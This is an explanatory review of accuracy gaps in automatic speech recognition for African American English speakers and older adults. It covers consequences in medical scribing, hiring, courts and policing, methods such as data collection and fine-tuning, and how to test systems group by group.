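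A few errors can also matter more than the rest. Medication errors were the most common, and Anderson and colleagues traced many of them to the transcripts. In a simulated visit by a pregnant patient, two scribes left out her aspirin allergy. Two clinicians judged that an average of three errors per visit could have caused moderate to severe harm. In the worst case, a doctor had ordered immediate hospital admission and antibiotics for a patient with pneumonia and sepsis. But according to the note, admission would be considered and antibiotics would start only if tests confirmed an infection.

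Estimates of how many AI scribe notes contain errors depend heavily on what counts as an error. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* reports errors in 31 of 44 drafts, or 70%. *One note in three* (2026) reports errors in 31% of 565 notes from three commercial scribes, after two AI models tried to refute each suspected error. That figure ranges from 28% to 97% depending on the standard used. The most striking errors in the 565 notes were fabrications rather than mishearings. Some notes of telephone calls described physical examinations, and others gave patients invented identities.

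The usual safeguard is for a clinician to read and sign the note, but signed notes still contain errors. Anderson and colleagues cite research that found errors in 4.8% to 71% of signed notes that doctors had dictated. The highest figure comes from an emergency department, where 15% of the notes had an error serious enough to affect a patient's safety. Atiku and colleagues list the 71% as a word error rate in one passage, but it is the share of notes with at least one error. Omissions are especially hard to catch because the clinician has to remember what is missing from the note.

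A wrong statement in a signed note can also spread. Sorin and Klang (2026) point out in *AI Scribe Safety* that other clinicians copy from notes, billing staff turn them into codes and other AI tools summarize them. They argue that researchers should follow errors through the patient's record instead of checking only the first draft, but their paper does not report such a study.

### Whether some patients get worse notes

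None of this research shows whether Black patients or older patients get worse notes than others. *Beyond Time Saved* examines six studies of AI scribes in everyday use, two of them at Kaiser Permanente, where thousands of physicians used the tool. All six measured time saved or clinicians' satisfaction, and none broke down its results by patients' language or demographic group. The paper also cautions that unequal word error rates are evidence only about the speech recognition component, not the finished note. Alabbad and Alhoshan (2026), in *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, reviewed 19 studies of systems that combine speech recognition with an LLM and found that researchers rarely tested systematically for equity. About half of those systems used Whisper, the model that added made-up sentences to transcripts of interviews with stroke survivors.

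Notes from automated scribes should also be compared with the notes doctors write themselves, which are not neutral either. *Beyond Time Saved* cites research in which clinicians more often described patients from minority backgrounds in stigmatizing terms. An automated scribe that mishears some patients could still give them a fairer note if it leaves out such language, but it could also keep the bias and add errors of its own.

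One study included patients with accents. According to HealthDay (2026), Ashok Reddy of the University of Washington and colleagues compared notes by 11 AI scribes with notes by 18 people on five standard cases from the Veterans Health Administration. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the AI notes were consistently worse. TechTarget adds that the tools performed less consistently with noise, face masks and non-native English speakers, and quotes a concern that they could widen disparities in care.

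The scores for individual cases, which the blog Awesome Capital (2026) reposted, don't show a particular problem with accents:

| Case | Human notes | AI notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain, patient and clinician in masks | 42.2 | 34.8 | 7.4 |
| Heart failure, visit with a nurse | 38.4 | 32.8 | 5.6 |
| Pharmacy visit, patient with an accent | 39.6 | 36.3 | 3.3 |
| New patient, patient and clinician with accents | 41.8 | 38.7 | 3.1 |

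The difference was smallest in the two cases with accents, and in both it could have been due to chance. But each case had its own medical problem and conversation, so the scores can't isolate the effect of an accent. To do that, researchers would need to have speakers of AAE and of mainstream English act out the same script and then compare the notes, which is fairly easy with simulated visits.

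Research on speech-based dementia screening comes closer to a medical decision. *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (2026) tested models in the UK that transcribe speech and then classify the speaker's cognitive health. The models wrongly flagged healthy multilingual speakers more often than healthy people who spoke only English. They also tended to overestimate the severity of decline in people with a South Yorkshire accent.

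In this case, the output that differs between groups is a diagnosis-like label rather than a transcript. Speech recognition was only part of the cause. What people talked about, including places and British prime ministers, also affected the result, so perfect transcripts might not have removed the bias. This was a pilot study that did not cover AAE, and no clinic in it relied on the models for decisions. Still, it shows why screening tools need testing on healthy people who speak differently. Current systems transcribe people with dementia poorly, so a tool that treats garbled transcripts as a sign of dementia could also flag healthy people whose speech the software transcribes poorly.

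### Recorded job interviews

In a one-way video interview, applicants record answers to set questions without an interviewer present. Pulitzer Center's *Are AI Hiring Tools Racist and Ableist?* (2023) describes software that transcribes the answers and an AI system that compares the text with interviews of current employees whom the company considers successful. Transcription errors may make an applicant look less like those employees.

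Speech recognition could misrepresent an AAE speaker's work experience by mistranscribing habitual "be". Suppose a job applicant says "I be training the new people", meaning that she does it regularly. If the transcript reads "I'll be training the new people", she seems to be describing a plan instead of experience. Research on speech recognition suggests that this kind of error is likely. Whether it would lower her score depends on the scoring system, and vendors seldom let outsiders test those systems.

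The best-documented dispute concerns an applicant known as D.K., a deaf Indigenous woman who speaks with a deaf accent. In March 2025, the ACLU (2025) filed a complaint against the software company Intuit and HireVue, which supplied Intuit's interview platform. D.K. had worked for Intuit for several years, with good reviews and annual bonuses, when she applied to become a seasonal manager. According to Public Justice, a legal organization, her supervisor had encouraged her to apply.

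The applicant did not get the job. National Law Review reports that some spoken parts of her interview had no subtitles, that the company allegedly refused her request for human captioning, and that the AI-generated feedback advised her to "practice active listening". The complaint, filed with Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, alleges discrimination based on both disability and race. HireVue has denied the allegations, according to New England Biz Law Update (2025).

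According to the complaint, D.K. could not fully follow the questions without subtitles, and HireVue's speech recognition was unlikely to transcribe her answers accurately. The first problem would be enough to harm her chances even if the software transcribed every word correctly, and it explains the advice about listening at least as well as the second does. The complaint supports its claim about transcription with research on other speakers, including a finding that systems get about half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing people. This research makes errors in her transcript probable. To establish that those errors kept her from getting the job, investigators would need the transcript, the score and a second score based on a corrected transcript.

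People who read a bad transcript may also think less of the speaker. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) reports an experiment using TED talks by four entrepreneurs of South Asian appearance, with AI-generated voices that had either Hindi or American accents. Errors in the subtitles lowered viewers' ratings of both the speaker and the content. The viewers could also hear the talks, so the effect might be larger for a recruiter who reads only the text, though it might be smaller if the recruiter knows that the software makes mistakes.

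Newer systems can use audio language models to score an answer directly from the recording, without a transcript, so an accent could affect the score even if the model recognizes every word.

*VIBE* (2026) offers some evidence that the effect is smaller in hiring than elsewhere. The benchmark measures how much a model's responses differ between groups of speakers. On recordings of 24 people with different first languages, the average difference by accent was lowest when models reviewed candidates, at 1.97, and highest when they gave advice, at 8.25. The ranking of models was similar on a second collection of accents. Small differences can still matter in hiring, because an employer who interviews only the top few applicants can reject someone over a fraction of a point.

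### Court reporters and African American English

Replacing the software with people would not solve the problem. *Testifying while Black* (Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues, 2019) tested 27 Philadelphia court reporters. Professional bodies certify court reporters at 95% or 98% accuracy, but the tests don't measure how well reporters understand AAE. The researchers played the reporters everyday sentences by AAE speakers and asked them to transcribe and then paraphrase what they heard.

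The court reporters transcribed about 83% of the words correctly and made at least one error in about two of every five sentences. They paraphrased only about a third of the sentences correctly, so they often misunderstood even sentences they had transcribed correctly. Some errors changed who did what. When a speaker said "He don't be in that neighborhood", meaning that he is not usually there, one reporter wrote "We going to be in this neighborhood".

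The court reporters got 17 words per hundred wrong, compared with the 35% error rate that the 2020 audit found for Black speakers across five commercial systems. The tasks were too different for these figures to show that people do better than software. The court reporters heard short, isolated sentences full of AAE features, without the context of a trial or the chance to ask a witness to repeat an answer, while the software transcribed interview clips of 5 to 50 seconds. To compare them properly, researchers would have to run current systems on the recordings that the court reporters heard.

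Transcription errors can affect a decision more directly in court than in a clinic. Appeal judges read the official transcript, usually without hearing the witness's voice. Jones and colleagues infer from the kinds of errors they found that a wrong word could affect a verdict or an appeal. Their experiment did not examine real trials, so it can't show how often this has happened.

### Police recordings

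Police video is harder to transcribe automatically than courtroom speech because it has traffic noise and several speakers, only one of whom wears a microphone. Field, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Developing Speech Processing Pipelines for Police Accountability*, tested speech recognition on body camera recordings of traffic stops. After further training on this kind of audio, the models had a word error rate of 12% to 13% for officers and 44% to 49% for the people they had stopped.

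Distance from the microphone probably explains much of the difference in errors between officers and drivers, since the officer wears the camera and the driver is sitting in a car. The figures don't show whether AAE adds further errors, because they compare officers with drivers rather than speakers of different dialects. Whatever the cause, a transcript that gets most of the officer's words right and nearly half of the driver's wrong gives a one-sided account of the stop, and even more of the driver's words may be wrong if the driver speaks AAE.

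Field and colleagues wanted to help reviewers check how officers behave, which mainly requires transcribing the officers' speech accurately. Police departments also use transcripts to write reports. Axon, which makes body cameras, sells a product called Draft One that turns the cameras' audio into a draft report for the officer to edit. The officer was at the scene and can correct the software's errors, but the person who was stopped has no part in the editing. An officer who misunderstood "He don't be in that neighborhood" at the time is unlikely to notice the same mistake in the draft.

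## Collecting and training on underrepresented speech

People who check transcripts miss many errors, so it would be better if systems made fewer. Developers have tried to reduce errors by training on more speech from the groups their systems recognize poorly. In experiments at Amazon and Google in 2022 and 2023, this cut errors for such groups by 5% to 10% in the main tests, leaving well over half of the gap with other speakers. Howard University and Google have since collected 600 hours of African American English, but their announcements don't report a measured gain in accuracy.

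### Gaps in the training data

The rarity of habitual "be" in the standard training collections is one sign of how little AAE they contain. *Spoken Corpora Data, Automatic Speech Recognition, and Bias Against African American Language* (2021) found that it was far rarer in Switchboard, Fisher, TIMIT, and the audiobook collection LibriSpeech than in CORAAL. It also appeared in fewer of the transcripts and next to a narrower range of words, so a recognizer has few examples to learn from, and those examples are much alike. Chang and colleagues trained their four recognizers on audiobooks from LibriSpeech.

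Companies also train on recordings of customers using their products. Markl and McNulty (2022) point out in *Language technology practitioners as language managers* that these customers don't represent the public as a whole. Smartphone ownership in the United States still differs by age and social class, so older and poorer people probably supply fewer recordings. The companies don't publish detailed descriptions of this data, so outsiders can't tell what share comes from people over 65. Markl and McNulty argue that developers need balanced amounts of speech from different groups, not just a sample that mirrors their customers.

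*Improving Speech Recognition for African American English with Audio Classification* (Garg, Huo and colleagues, 2023) reports a rare figure for the amount of AAE in a company's training data. Only 5% of the voice queries in one Google training set came from southern states, and the researchers' software classified just 2% of those as AAE, or one query in a thousand of the whole set.

Training text also matters for recognizers with an LLM decoder. The estimate that AAE makes up at most 0.18% of documents in open text collections may even be too high. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three AAE speakers to check web texts that a classifier had labeled as AAE. The speakers found AAE features in fewer than half, and many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. They judged 51% of the texts with AAE features unlikely to have been written by a native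 speaker. Some of these came from companies imitating AAE on social media.

Filters then remove much of the available AAE. C4, a widely used collection of web text, leaves out pages containing any term on a banned list. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) found that this list removed 42% of AAE documents and 6.2% of documents in white-aligned English. Newer filters use models to judge text quality, and 13 of the 16 that Deas and colleagues tested were more likely to remove AAE than mainstream English. Most of them treated transcripts of AAE conversation better than tweets or song lyrics, but few such transcripts are online. Neither study tested speech recognition, so the effect of these gaps on automatic transcripts is still a guess.

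### Project Elevate Black Voices

Many Black users change how they talk to devices, so more recordings from products would not fully solve the problem. Heldreth (2023), in *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices*, writes that Google's product recordings rarely contain natural AAE because users change their speech, and that privacy rules also limit the use of these recordings. In September 2023, Google and Howard, a historically Black university in Washington, DC, announced a project to collect natural AAE directly from its speakers.

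Howard's team held public events in several cities, where local Black panelists discussed Black culture, technology and AI. At the end of each event, the team invited people to sign up for three weeks of recording. According to Washingtonian's *How Howard University Is Helping Tech Understand Black Speech* (2025), more than 530 people took part and received up to $599 each for answering questions such as "What are your hobbies?" A Black-owned company transcribed the answers. Howard University reports 600 hours of recordings from 32 states. That is almost four times as much speech as CORAAL contains, and a little over an hour per person.

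An interviewer can affect how people speak. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) uses only the 48 of CORAAL's more than 220 interviews in which an African American interviewer knew the speaker well, because people may shift toward standard English with anyone else. Howard's use of Black organizers and local panelists probably reduces this problem, but the participants still knew they were speaking for a technology project, so they may have talked more carefully than they do at home.

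Howard owns the dataset and controls its licensing. Google pays for the project and has a license to use the recordings commercially. Apart from Google, only researchers at historically Black colleges and universities can get the first version, and they have to apply to use it for a specific study. Howard will consider other applicants later and intends to favor those whose work matches the project's values.

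The project has not yet shown how much the data improve recognition. Howard's release and Google's announcement give no error rates, and in October 2026 *Howard University And Google Are Teaching AI To Understand Black Voices* (Hill, 2026) still described the improvement as work in progress. Even if Google's products get better for Black users, other changes could explain it. The clearest evidence would come from training the same model with and without the 600 hours, then testing both versions on AAE speakers from outside the project.

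Existing archives could supply more speech. Moeller, Davis and colleagues (2024) describe turning African American oral histories from a University of Florida archive of more than 600 interviews into a collection with transcripts matched to the audio. Oral historians often interview older people, so such archives could also help reduce the shortage of recordings of older Black Americans.

### How researchers collect older speech

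Collections of older people's speech differ in how much researchers control what people say. Wang and colleagues, who built the WildElder collection of Mandarin speech, list three earlier Chinese collections. In AISHELL-ASR0060, people aged 55 and over read from a script. In a second collection, made for research on cognitive health, speakers complete set tasks. The third, SeniorTalk, contains conversations between recruited participants. These methods produce cleaner recordings but limit the topics and make the speech less spontaneous.

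For WildElder, the team searched video platforms for phrases such as "80 years old" and "nursing home", and looked for channels run by older people. They found 619 videos with more than 71 hours of material. They cut the videos into short clips by hand and discarded any with younger speakers, overlapping voices, loud music or badly distorted sound. This left 33.7 hours, less than half of the original material.

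Annotators transcribed the clips, including stutters and repetitions, and labeled each speaker's age group, gender and strength of accent. Checkers compared random samples with the audio and sent back any batch in which fewer than 95% of the clips were correct.

The older people's speech collected from online videos is natural and covers many subjects, but it is probably easier to transcribe than older people's speech in general. People who appear in online videos are likely to be healthier and more talkative than others their age. Discarding poor audio also removes the conditions in which a quiet voice is hardest to hear.

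### Fine-tuning on a group's own speech

Developers can use such a collection for fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller set of recordings. The software gives the model a recording and calculates how improbable the model considers the correct transcript. It then adjusts the model's internal weights θ slightly to make that transcript more probable, and repeats this for the whole collection, usually several times:

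θ′ = θ − η · ∇L(θ),  L(θ) = −log P(correct transcript | audio, θ)

The gradient ∇L(θ) measures how a small change in each weight would affect L, and the learning rate η sets the size of the adjustment. Large adjustments adapt the model to the new voices faster but overwrite more of what it learned from other speakers.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned several models on 26.7 hours of WildElder and tested them on speakers who were not in the training set. These are the character error rates:

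| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny | 53.5% | 32.2% |
| Whisper small | 29.0% | 20.3% |
| Whisper medium | 23.4% | 16.1% |
| Conformer-WenetSpeech | 16.4% | 13.5% |

Fine-tuning helped every model. But Conformer-WenetSpeech, which had already been trained on a large collection of Mandarin speech, did almost as well without fine-tuning as Whisper medium did with it. Choosing a model suited to the language can therefore matter almost as much as training on older voices.

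Wang and colleagues report no results for younger speakers, so their experiment can't show whether fine-tuning narrowed an age gap or made the models worse for other people. Like the Dutch version of Whisper tuned on older speakers, the models may do worse on recordings from other sources.

For AAE, fine-tuning could also target single features, and Mojarad and Tang suggest labeling shortened pronunciations in the training data.

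### Finding African American English in unlabeled recordings

Fine-tuning works best on recordings that resemble a product's actual use, and long interviews are a poor match for short voice queries. Garg and colleagues at Google had about 43 hours of AAE from CORAAL and YouTube, and several hundred million queries without transcripts or dialect labels. They used the small set to search the large one:

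1. They trained a classifier to tell AAE from other American English. A large speech model turns a recording into numbers, and a small network converts the average of those numbers into a score between 0 and 1.
2. They ran it on queries from southern areas where AAE is common and from the 70 largest metropolitan areas. They kept the 8.4 million queries that scored at least 0.7, about 1.8% of the total.
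3. A larger recognizer, called the teacher, transcribed these queries, so people didn't have to.
4. They fine-tuned a smaller recognizer, designed to transcribe speech as it arrives, on the queries and the teacher's transcripts.

People transcribed the test queries. The "mainstream" queries in the table are ones with a low classifier score, so they may include other accents. The figures are WER:

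| Queries used for fine-tuning | AAE, South | Mainstream, other regions | AAE, large cities | Mainstream, large cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 5.2% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| All | 6.0% | 5.2% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| Southern only | 6.1% | 5.5% | 6.4% | 4.5% |
| Large cities only | 6.3% | 5.4% | 6.4% | 4.4% |

Training on all the queries cut the error rate for AAE speakers in the South by 8% and left the rate for mainstream speakers unchanged, so the gap shrank from 1.3 points to 0.8. In the large cities, the gap shrank less, from 2.3 points to 2.0. When the team tripled the learning rate, the error rate for southern AAE speakers fell only to 6.2%, and the rate for mainstream speakers rose to 5.3%.

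The team also compared short phrases that occurred in both AAE and mainstream queries. The error rate on these phrases fell from 2.1% to 1.8% for AAE speakers and rose from 1.2% to 1.3% for the other speakers. Since the words were the same, the model must have become better at recognizing AAE pronunciation.

In Garg and colleagues' study, training on the full set gave both groups lower error rates than training on southern queries alone. The southern queries produced the smallest relative gap because mainstream speakers got worse transcripts. Garg and colleagues treat that small gap as one reason for developers to choose data carefully instead of simply adding more, but a developer who looked only at the gap would pick the version that was worse for both groups.

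The gains may not extend to all AAE speakers. The classifier found 95% of the AAE queries in a checked sample of 100 but only 31% in a larger set, so Google's figure of 2% for AAE in its southern training data is probably too low. The same classifier also selected the AAE test queries, so the results cover only people whose AAE it can detect. Garg and colleagues call for tests on recordings selected in some other way. The smaller model can also learn the teacher model's mistakes, such as transcribing "I be" as "I'll be".

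### Sampling poorly served groups more often

In *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition* (2022), Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues used Alexa's errors, rather than a dialect, to decide which speakers to focus on. They first looked for ZIP codes where at least 75% of residents shared a census trait, and chose a trait associated with an especially large drop in the recognizer's confidence. The paper doesn't name the trait. The 431 ZIP codes where it was common supplied only 0.8% of the training data.

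The team also grouped people by voice, without any information about who they were. Software turned the start of each recording, where people say the wake word, into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar voices. After averaging these for each speaker, it sorted the speakers into 50 clusters so as to minimize

Σᵢ ‖vᵢ − μ(i)‖²

where vᵢ is the list for speaker i and μ(i) is the average for that speaker's cluster. The team then took the 10% of clusters in which the recognizer had the least confidence. WER for these people was 65% higher than for everyone else, while in the ZIP codes it was 42% higher. The two figures come from different recordings, but grouping by voice seems to find more people with worse transcripts.

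The team did not analyze who these people were. They could be older people, children or AAE speakers, and a company that doesn't know which can't easily recruit more of them. Low confidence is also an imperfect guide to errors, because a recognizer that confidently changes "I be" to "I'll be" would appear to be working well.

Dheram and colleagues tested remedies only for the ZIP code group. They raised its share of the training data from 0.8% to 9%, using transcripts generated by a teacher model. In a separate version, they gave the recognizer an extra input indicating whether the speaker belongs to the group, so that it could adjust how it processes the sound.

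| Version | Errors, ZIP code group | Errors, everyone else | How much higher the group's WER was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 56% |
| More recordings | 5% fewer | 1.6% more | 46% |
| Group input | 10% fewer | 1.6% more | 39% |
| Both | 9% fewer | 1.6% more | 40% |

The extra recordings gave no benefit beyond that of the group input, probably because ZIP codes poorly predict how people speak. A classifier the team trained to recognize the group's speech detected it in only 40% of the added recordings.

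Dheram and colleagues consider the loss for other users insignificant, but if it is real, it affects about 99% of speakers. If everyone talks to Alexa equally often, the group input would cause roughly ten new errors among other users for each error it prevented in the group. One can still defend that trade, since each person in the large group loses very little and the small group started with far worse service. But it is a choice, and readers can't see it from the size of the gap alone.

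### Adapting to one person's voice

Adapting a system to a single user avoids this trade-off, because the changes affect only that person's transcripts. In the 2008 Supreme Court study, this kind of adaptation cut the error rate by a third for the justice whose transcripts had the most errors.

That method suits only older acoustic models. With current ones, developers can instead leave a model's weights W unchanged and train a small correction for each user:

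W′ = W + BA

The matrices B and A contain far fewer numbers than W, so a phone could store the correction and might not need to send any recordings elsewhere. The gains would probably be smaller than in 2008, because a current system that already gets most of someone's words right has less room to improve.

Adapting a system to one person's voice takes the most work for the people it recognizes worst. It can require hundreds of recorded sentences, as it did for the justices. If the system learns from its own transcripts, they will be least reliable for the users who most need help. Correcting hundreds of them by hand is tedious, and someone with dementia may not be able to do it. Voices also change with age and illness, so users would have to repeat the process from time to time.

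### Consent, surveillance and profit

The people in WildElder appeared in public videos, and the paper does not describe asking for their permission. Even if they, or whoever filmed them, chose to publish the videos, that is different from agreeing to join a dataset that labels their voices by age, gender and accent, especially since Wang and colleagues offer the data for "speaker profiling" as well as speech recognition. The team also used "nursing home" as a search term, and some residents may not have been able to consent even to the video. Deas and colleagues similarly warn that collecting more AAE text without its speakers' consent could increase risks to their privacy.

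A classifier that helps improve recognition can also be used to screen people by race. Google's needs only a short recording to label someone's speech as AAE, and a landlord or call center could use a similar one to guess callers' race and screen them. Google anonymized its queries, which protects the people who made them but doesn't limit how anyone uses such a classifier. More accurate recognition would also make it easier to monitor Black people's calls automatically. Keeping systems inaccurate would protect people poorly, because police and companies could still monitor them and act on worse transcripts. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* lists surveillance and policing among the areas where misrecognition can already endanger AAE speakers. Limiting how organizations may use the technology would address these dangers more directly.

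Lucretia Williams, who leads the project at Howard, told Washingtonian that in such research "the researchers get more out of it than the actual participants". To address this, Howard paid participants and kept ownership of the recordings. The payment of up to $599 for about an hour of recorded speech, spread over three weeks, is substantial, but Google may use the recordings in its products for years. Neither Howard's nor Google's announcement mentions giving participants a share of later revenue.

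Howard's control over access helps prevent misuse, but as long as other companies can't use the recordings, Black customers of Apple or Amazon don't benefit from them, and Google has an advantage over its competitors. Howard could use its ownership to get more in return, for example by requiring companies that license the data to publish their error rates for AAE speakers.

### Differences within African American English

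Treating AAE as a single category can hide groups of speakers whom a system still recognizes poorly. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* notes that early research concentrated on urban, working-class Black men, and that the dialect varies by region, gender and generation. Slang also changes, so a dataset becomes outdated. Google's classifier was trained on YouTube videos and CORAAL interviews from only three communities. Howard's project covers far more places, but its 530 people in 32 states average only about 17 per state, too few to measure accuracy in each one. According to Washingtonian, the team hopes to add other dialects of the African diaspora spoken in the United States.

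Training on speech from some AAE speakers can still reduce errors for others, because the regional varieties share many features. In Google's experiment, training on southern queries alone lowered the error rate for AAE speakers in large cities to 6.4%, the same rate as training on queries from those cities. The classifier had selected speakers whose speech it rated as similar, so the benefit may be smaller for people with less typical speech. Developers could check this by reporting results separately by region and age.

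### Whether balanced data would be enough

Markl and McNulty cite research on read speech in which adding women's voices to the training data improved recognition for women without worsening it for men. At Amazon, the ZIP code group's share of the training data grew elevenfold, but its error rate remained 46% higher than everyone else's. In WildElder, both men and women contributed many recordings, yet the best fine-tuned model made about 60% more errors for men.

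Neither Amazon nor Google tried balanced data, so this evidence doesn't show that it would fail. Amazon's group made up only 9% of the training data, and many of its recordings lacked the speech patterns the team was looking for. Both companies also relied on transcripts produced by other recognizers, which may have trouble with the same speakers.

Part of the gap may still remain, because human transcribers also find some groups harder to understand. At Amazon, when three people independently transcribed the same recording, all three transcripts differed 26% of the time for the ZIP code group and 17% of the time for others. A model trained on human transcripts may therefore learn more mistakes about that group's speech. Some words, such as "pace" and a shortened "paced", also sound the same however much data a model has.

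General improvements in speech recognition have so far reduced errors for Black speakers more than targeted training has. Their error rate on Fair-Speech fell far more from wav2vec 2.0 to the larger Qwen3-ASR than the 5% to 10% drop in the Amazon and Google experiments. But a wide gap between Black and white speakers remained, so better data is still needed. Amazon's and Google's recognizers were small by current standards, with 39 million and 120 million weights respectively, and a larger model might gain more or less from the same methods.

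Howard's 600 hours of AAE speech would allow a better test of whether unbalanced training data causes the errors. A developer could train one model on the usual mix of speech and another on equal amounts of AAE and mainstream speech, recorded in the same way and transcribed by people who know both varieties. If the balanced model still made more errors for AAE speakers than for mainstream speakers, developers would have to look for the cause in the model's design or in the speech itself.

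## Testing systems group by group

A developer who adds African American English or older voices to the training data needs to test whether the gap has narrowed. The test needs to report each group separately, because an overall word error rate can hide a large change in one group. If Black speakers make up 5% of a test set and their error rate doubles from 10% to 20%, the overall rate rises by only half a point. The test also needs more speakers and closer matching than many published comparisons have had. Developers seldom test for such gaps themselves. Metzger and colleagues found that only 12 of the 61 benchmark evaluations in reports on 16 systems took accent diversity into account.

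### Difference and ratio

Two of the models that Ginjala and colleagues ran on Fair-Speech show how much depends on the way a tester compares groups:

| | wav2vec 2.0 large | Qwen3-ASR 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| WER, Black speakers | 41.6% | 8.45% |
| WER, white speakers | 26.3% | 2.79% |
| Difference | 15.3 points | 5.7 points |
| Ratio | 1.58 | 3.03 |

Qwen3-ASR has the smaller gap by the difference, and wav2vec 2.0 has the smaller gap by the ratio.

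Users can estimate from the difference how much extra correcting to expect. In a 100-word message, wav2vec 2.0 would make about 15 more errors for a typical Black speaker than for a typical white speaker, and Qwen3-ASR about six more. The ratio shows how unevenly the errors fall, whatever their total number, so Ginjala and colleagues prefer it for comparing accurate models with inaccurate ones. Developers can take a rising ratio as a warning that recent improvements have helped some speakers proportionally less than others.

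Each measure can mislead on its own. Error rates of 0.6% and 0.2% for two groups have a ratio of 3, but few users would notice the difference. The ratio also changes if testers count correct words instead of errors. Qwen3-ASR got about 92% of words right for Black speakers and 97% for white speakers, compared with 58% and 74% for wav2vec 2.0, so it looks more equal by correct words even though its ratio of error rates is larger.

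A Black customer choosing between the two models needs only their error rates for Black speakers, 8.45% and 41.6%. Ginjala and colleagues call wav2vec 2.0's small ratio "low-accuracy parity" and recommend publishing each group's error rate with a relative measure.

One wrong word can make a whole spoken command fail. If errors occurred independently, the chance of a five-word command having no errors would be (1 − WER)⁵. With wav2vec 2.0, that is 7% for Black speakers and 22% for white speakers. With Qwen3-ASR, it is 64% and 87%. The newer model is far better for both groups, but the gap in error-free commands is wider, at over 20 points compared with 15. These figures are rough because real errors cluster, but they are a good reason to count successful requests as well as word errors.

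### The reference group

The size of a gap also depends on which group serves as the reference. Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested Dutch systems on children, teenagers, non-native speakers and 68 people aged 65 or over. They compared each group with the one that had the lowest error rate, and also with a "norm" group of native adults. The results for older people talking to a machine show how far the two comparisons can diverge. The model is the small version of Whisper, before and after fine-tuning on a large collection of adult Dutch speech:

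| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| WER, older adults | 50.9% | 43.9% |
| WER, teenagers (lowest) | 40.6% | 37.6% |
| WER, norm group | 54.1% | 22.7% |
| Older adults' gap to teenagers | 10.3 points | 6.3 points |
| Older adults' gap to norm group | −3.2 points | 21.2 points |

Fine-tuning improved transcripts for older people. It narrowed their gap with teenagers by four points but widened their gap with the norm group by 24. The norm group gained most because its recordings came from the same collection as the fine-tuning data. The norm group was also recorded in telephone conversations, while the older people and teenagers were talking to a machine, so comparing older people with the norm group mixes differences in age and task. Testers can avoid both problems by giving every group the same task and choosing the reference group before they see the results.

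Patel and colleagues also warn against relying on averages. In most of their groups, the median error rate was lower than the mean, because a few recordings had extremely bad transcripts. They recommend also reporting the median and the standard deviation. When the mean is far above the median, users can see that the system usually works better than its average but sometimes fails badly.

Testers can also handle extreme failures by capping the error rate of each recording, as *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) does, so that one very bad transcript can't dominate the average. A cap hides how much text a system invented, so testers who use one should count invented text separately.

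### Comparable speakers and recordings

To reduce the influence of talkative people, Herron and colleagues recommend averaging by speaker before averaging by group. For a group of S speakers,

WER of the group = (1/S) · Σₛ (average WER of speaker s's recordings)

Suppose one speaker makes 90 recordings with a WER of 10% and another makes 10 with a WER of 50%. Averaging over recordings gives 14%, while averaging over speakers gives 30%. The 30% figure better describes what members of the group experience. Averaging over speakers also avoids treating many recordings of one voice as independent evidence.

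Herron and colleagues also advise holding other traits constant when comparing groups. On Fair-Speech, this removed the apparent gaps by age and gender but not the one by ethnicity. To check whether the groups in a dataset are comparable, they suggest comparing error rates for people in their thirties and people in their fifties. Voices change little in middle age, so a large difference probably means that the two groups differ in something besides age.

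Having every speaker say the same sentences isolates the effect of how they sound. But Herron and colleagues point out that this method can't accurately estimate the gap between groups that use different grammar in daily life. So a test for AAE speakers also needs some free conversation.

Testing combined groups, such as older Black men, can reveal gaps that broad categories hide. Herron and colleagues cite Dutch research in which the difference between male and female speakers was smallest among children, and the difference between age groups was largest among women. But dividing people more finely leaves fewer in each group. In Fair-Speech, the combined group with Whisper's highest error rate was made up of Native Hawaiian speakers, although Native Hawaiians overall had a much lower error rate than Black speakers. Herron and colleagues warn that picking out the extremes among many small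 groups can easily lead to false conclusions. Testers who care about a particular combined group should name it in advance and recruit enough people from it.

Recording quality also needs to be similar across groups. Herron and colleagues dropped recordings from their analysis if the speech was less than 10 decibels louder than the background noise. That is sensible for testing the software alone, but a test of a whole service should keep the conditions in which people use it, because equipment can affect groups differently. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 400 studies, cites evidence that telephone compression degrades women's speech more than men's. A call center that tests its software on studio recordings would miss this difference.

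Herron and colleagues excluded speakers whose error rates were more than three standard deviations from the mean, so that one unusual voice would not represent a whole group. In a test of older people, however, this could exclude speakers with dementia or very weak voices, who may be the most important to include. Reporting results with and without the outliers would show how much they affect the error rates.

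Test recordings should also use new speakers and new sentences. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (2026) sorts test recordings by whether the speaker, the sentence or both had appeared in the training data. Errors were lowest on sentences that the same person had recorded for training. The groups differed in other ways, so familiarity may not fully explain this result. Still, the paper warns that testing on reused sentences can make a system look more accurate than it will be on new text. The same caution applies to a developer who trains on one part of CORAAL and tests on another.

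### How many speakers a test needs

Testers can use Herron and colleagues' formula to work out how many speakers each group needs. In the researchers' own example, the gap δ is 0.10 (ten percentage points) and the spread σ between speakers is 0.15. They specify 95% confidence and a power of 0.8, which means an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size if it exists. They also describe the test as one-sided, so it looks for a higher error rate in one particular group. For these settings, z_α is 1.645 and z_β is 0.842:

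n > 2 · (z_α + z_β)² · σ² / δ² = 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.15² / 0.10² = 27.8

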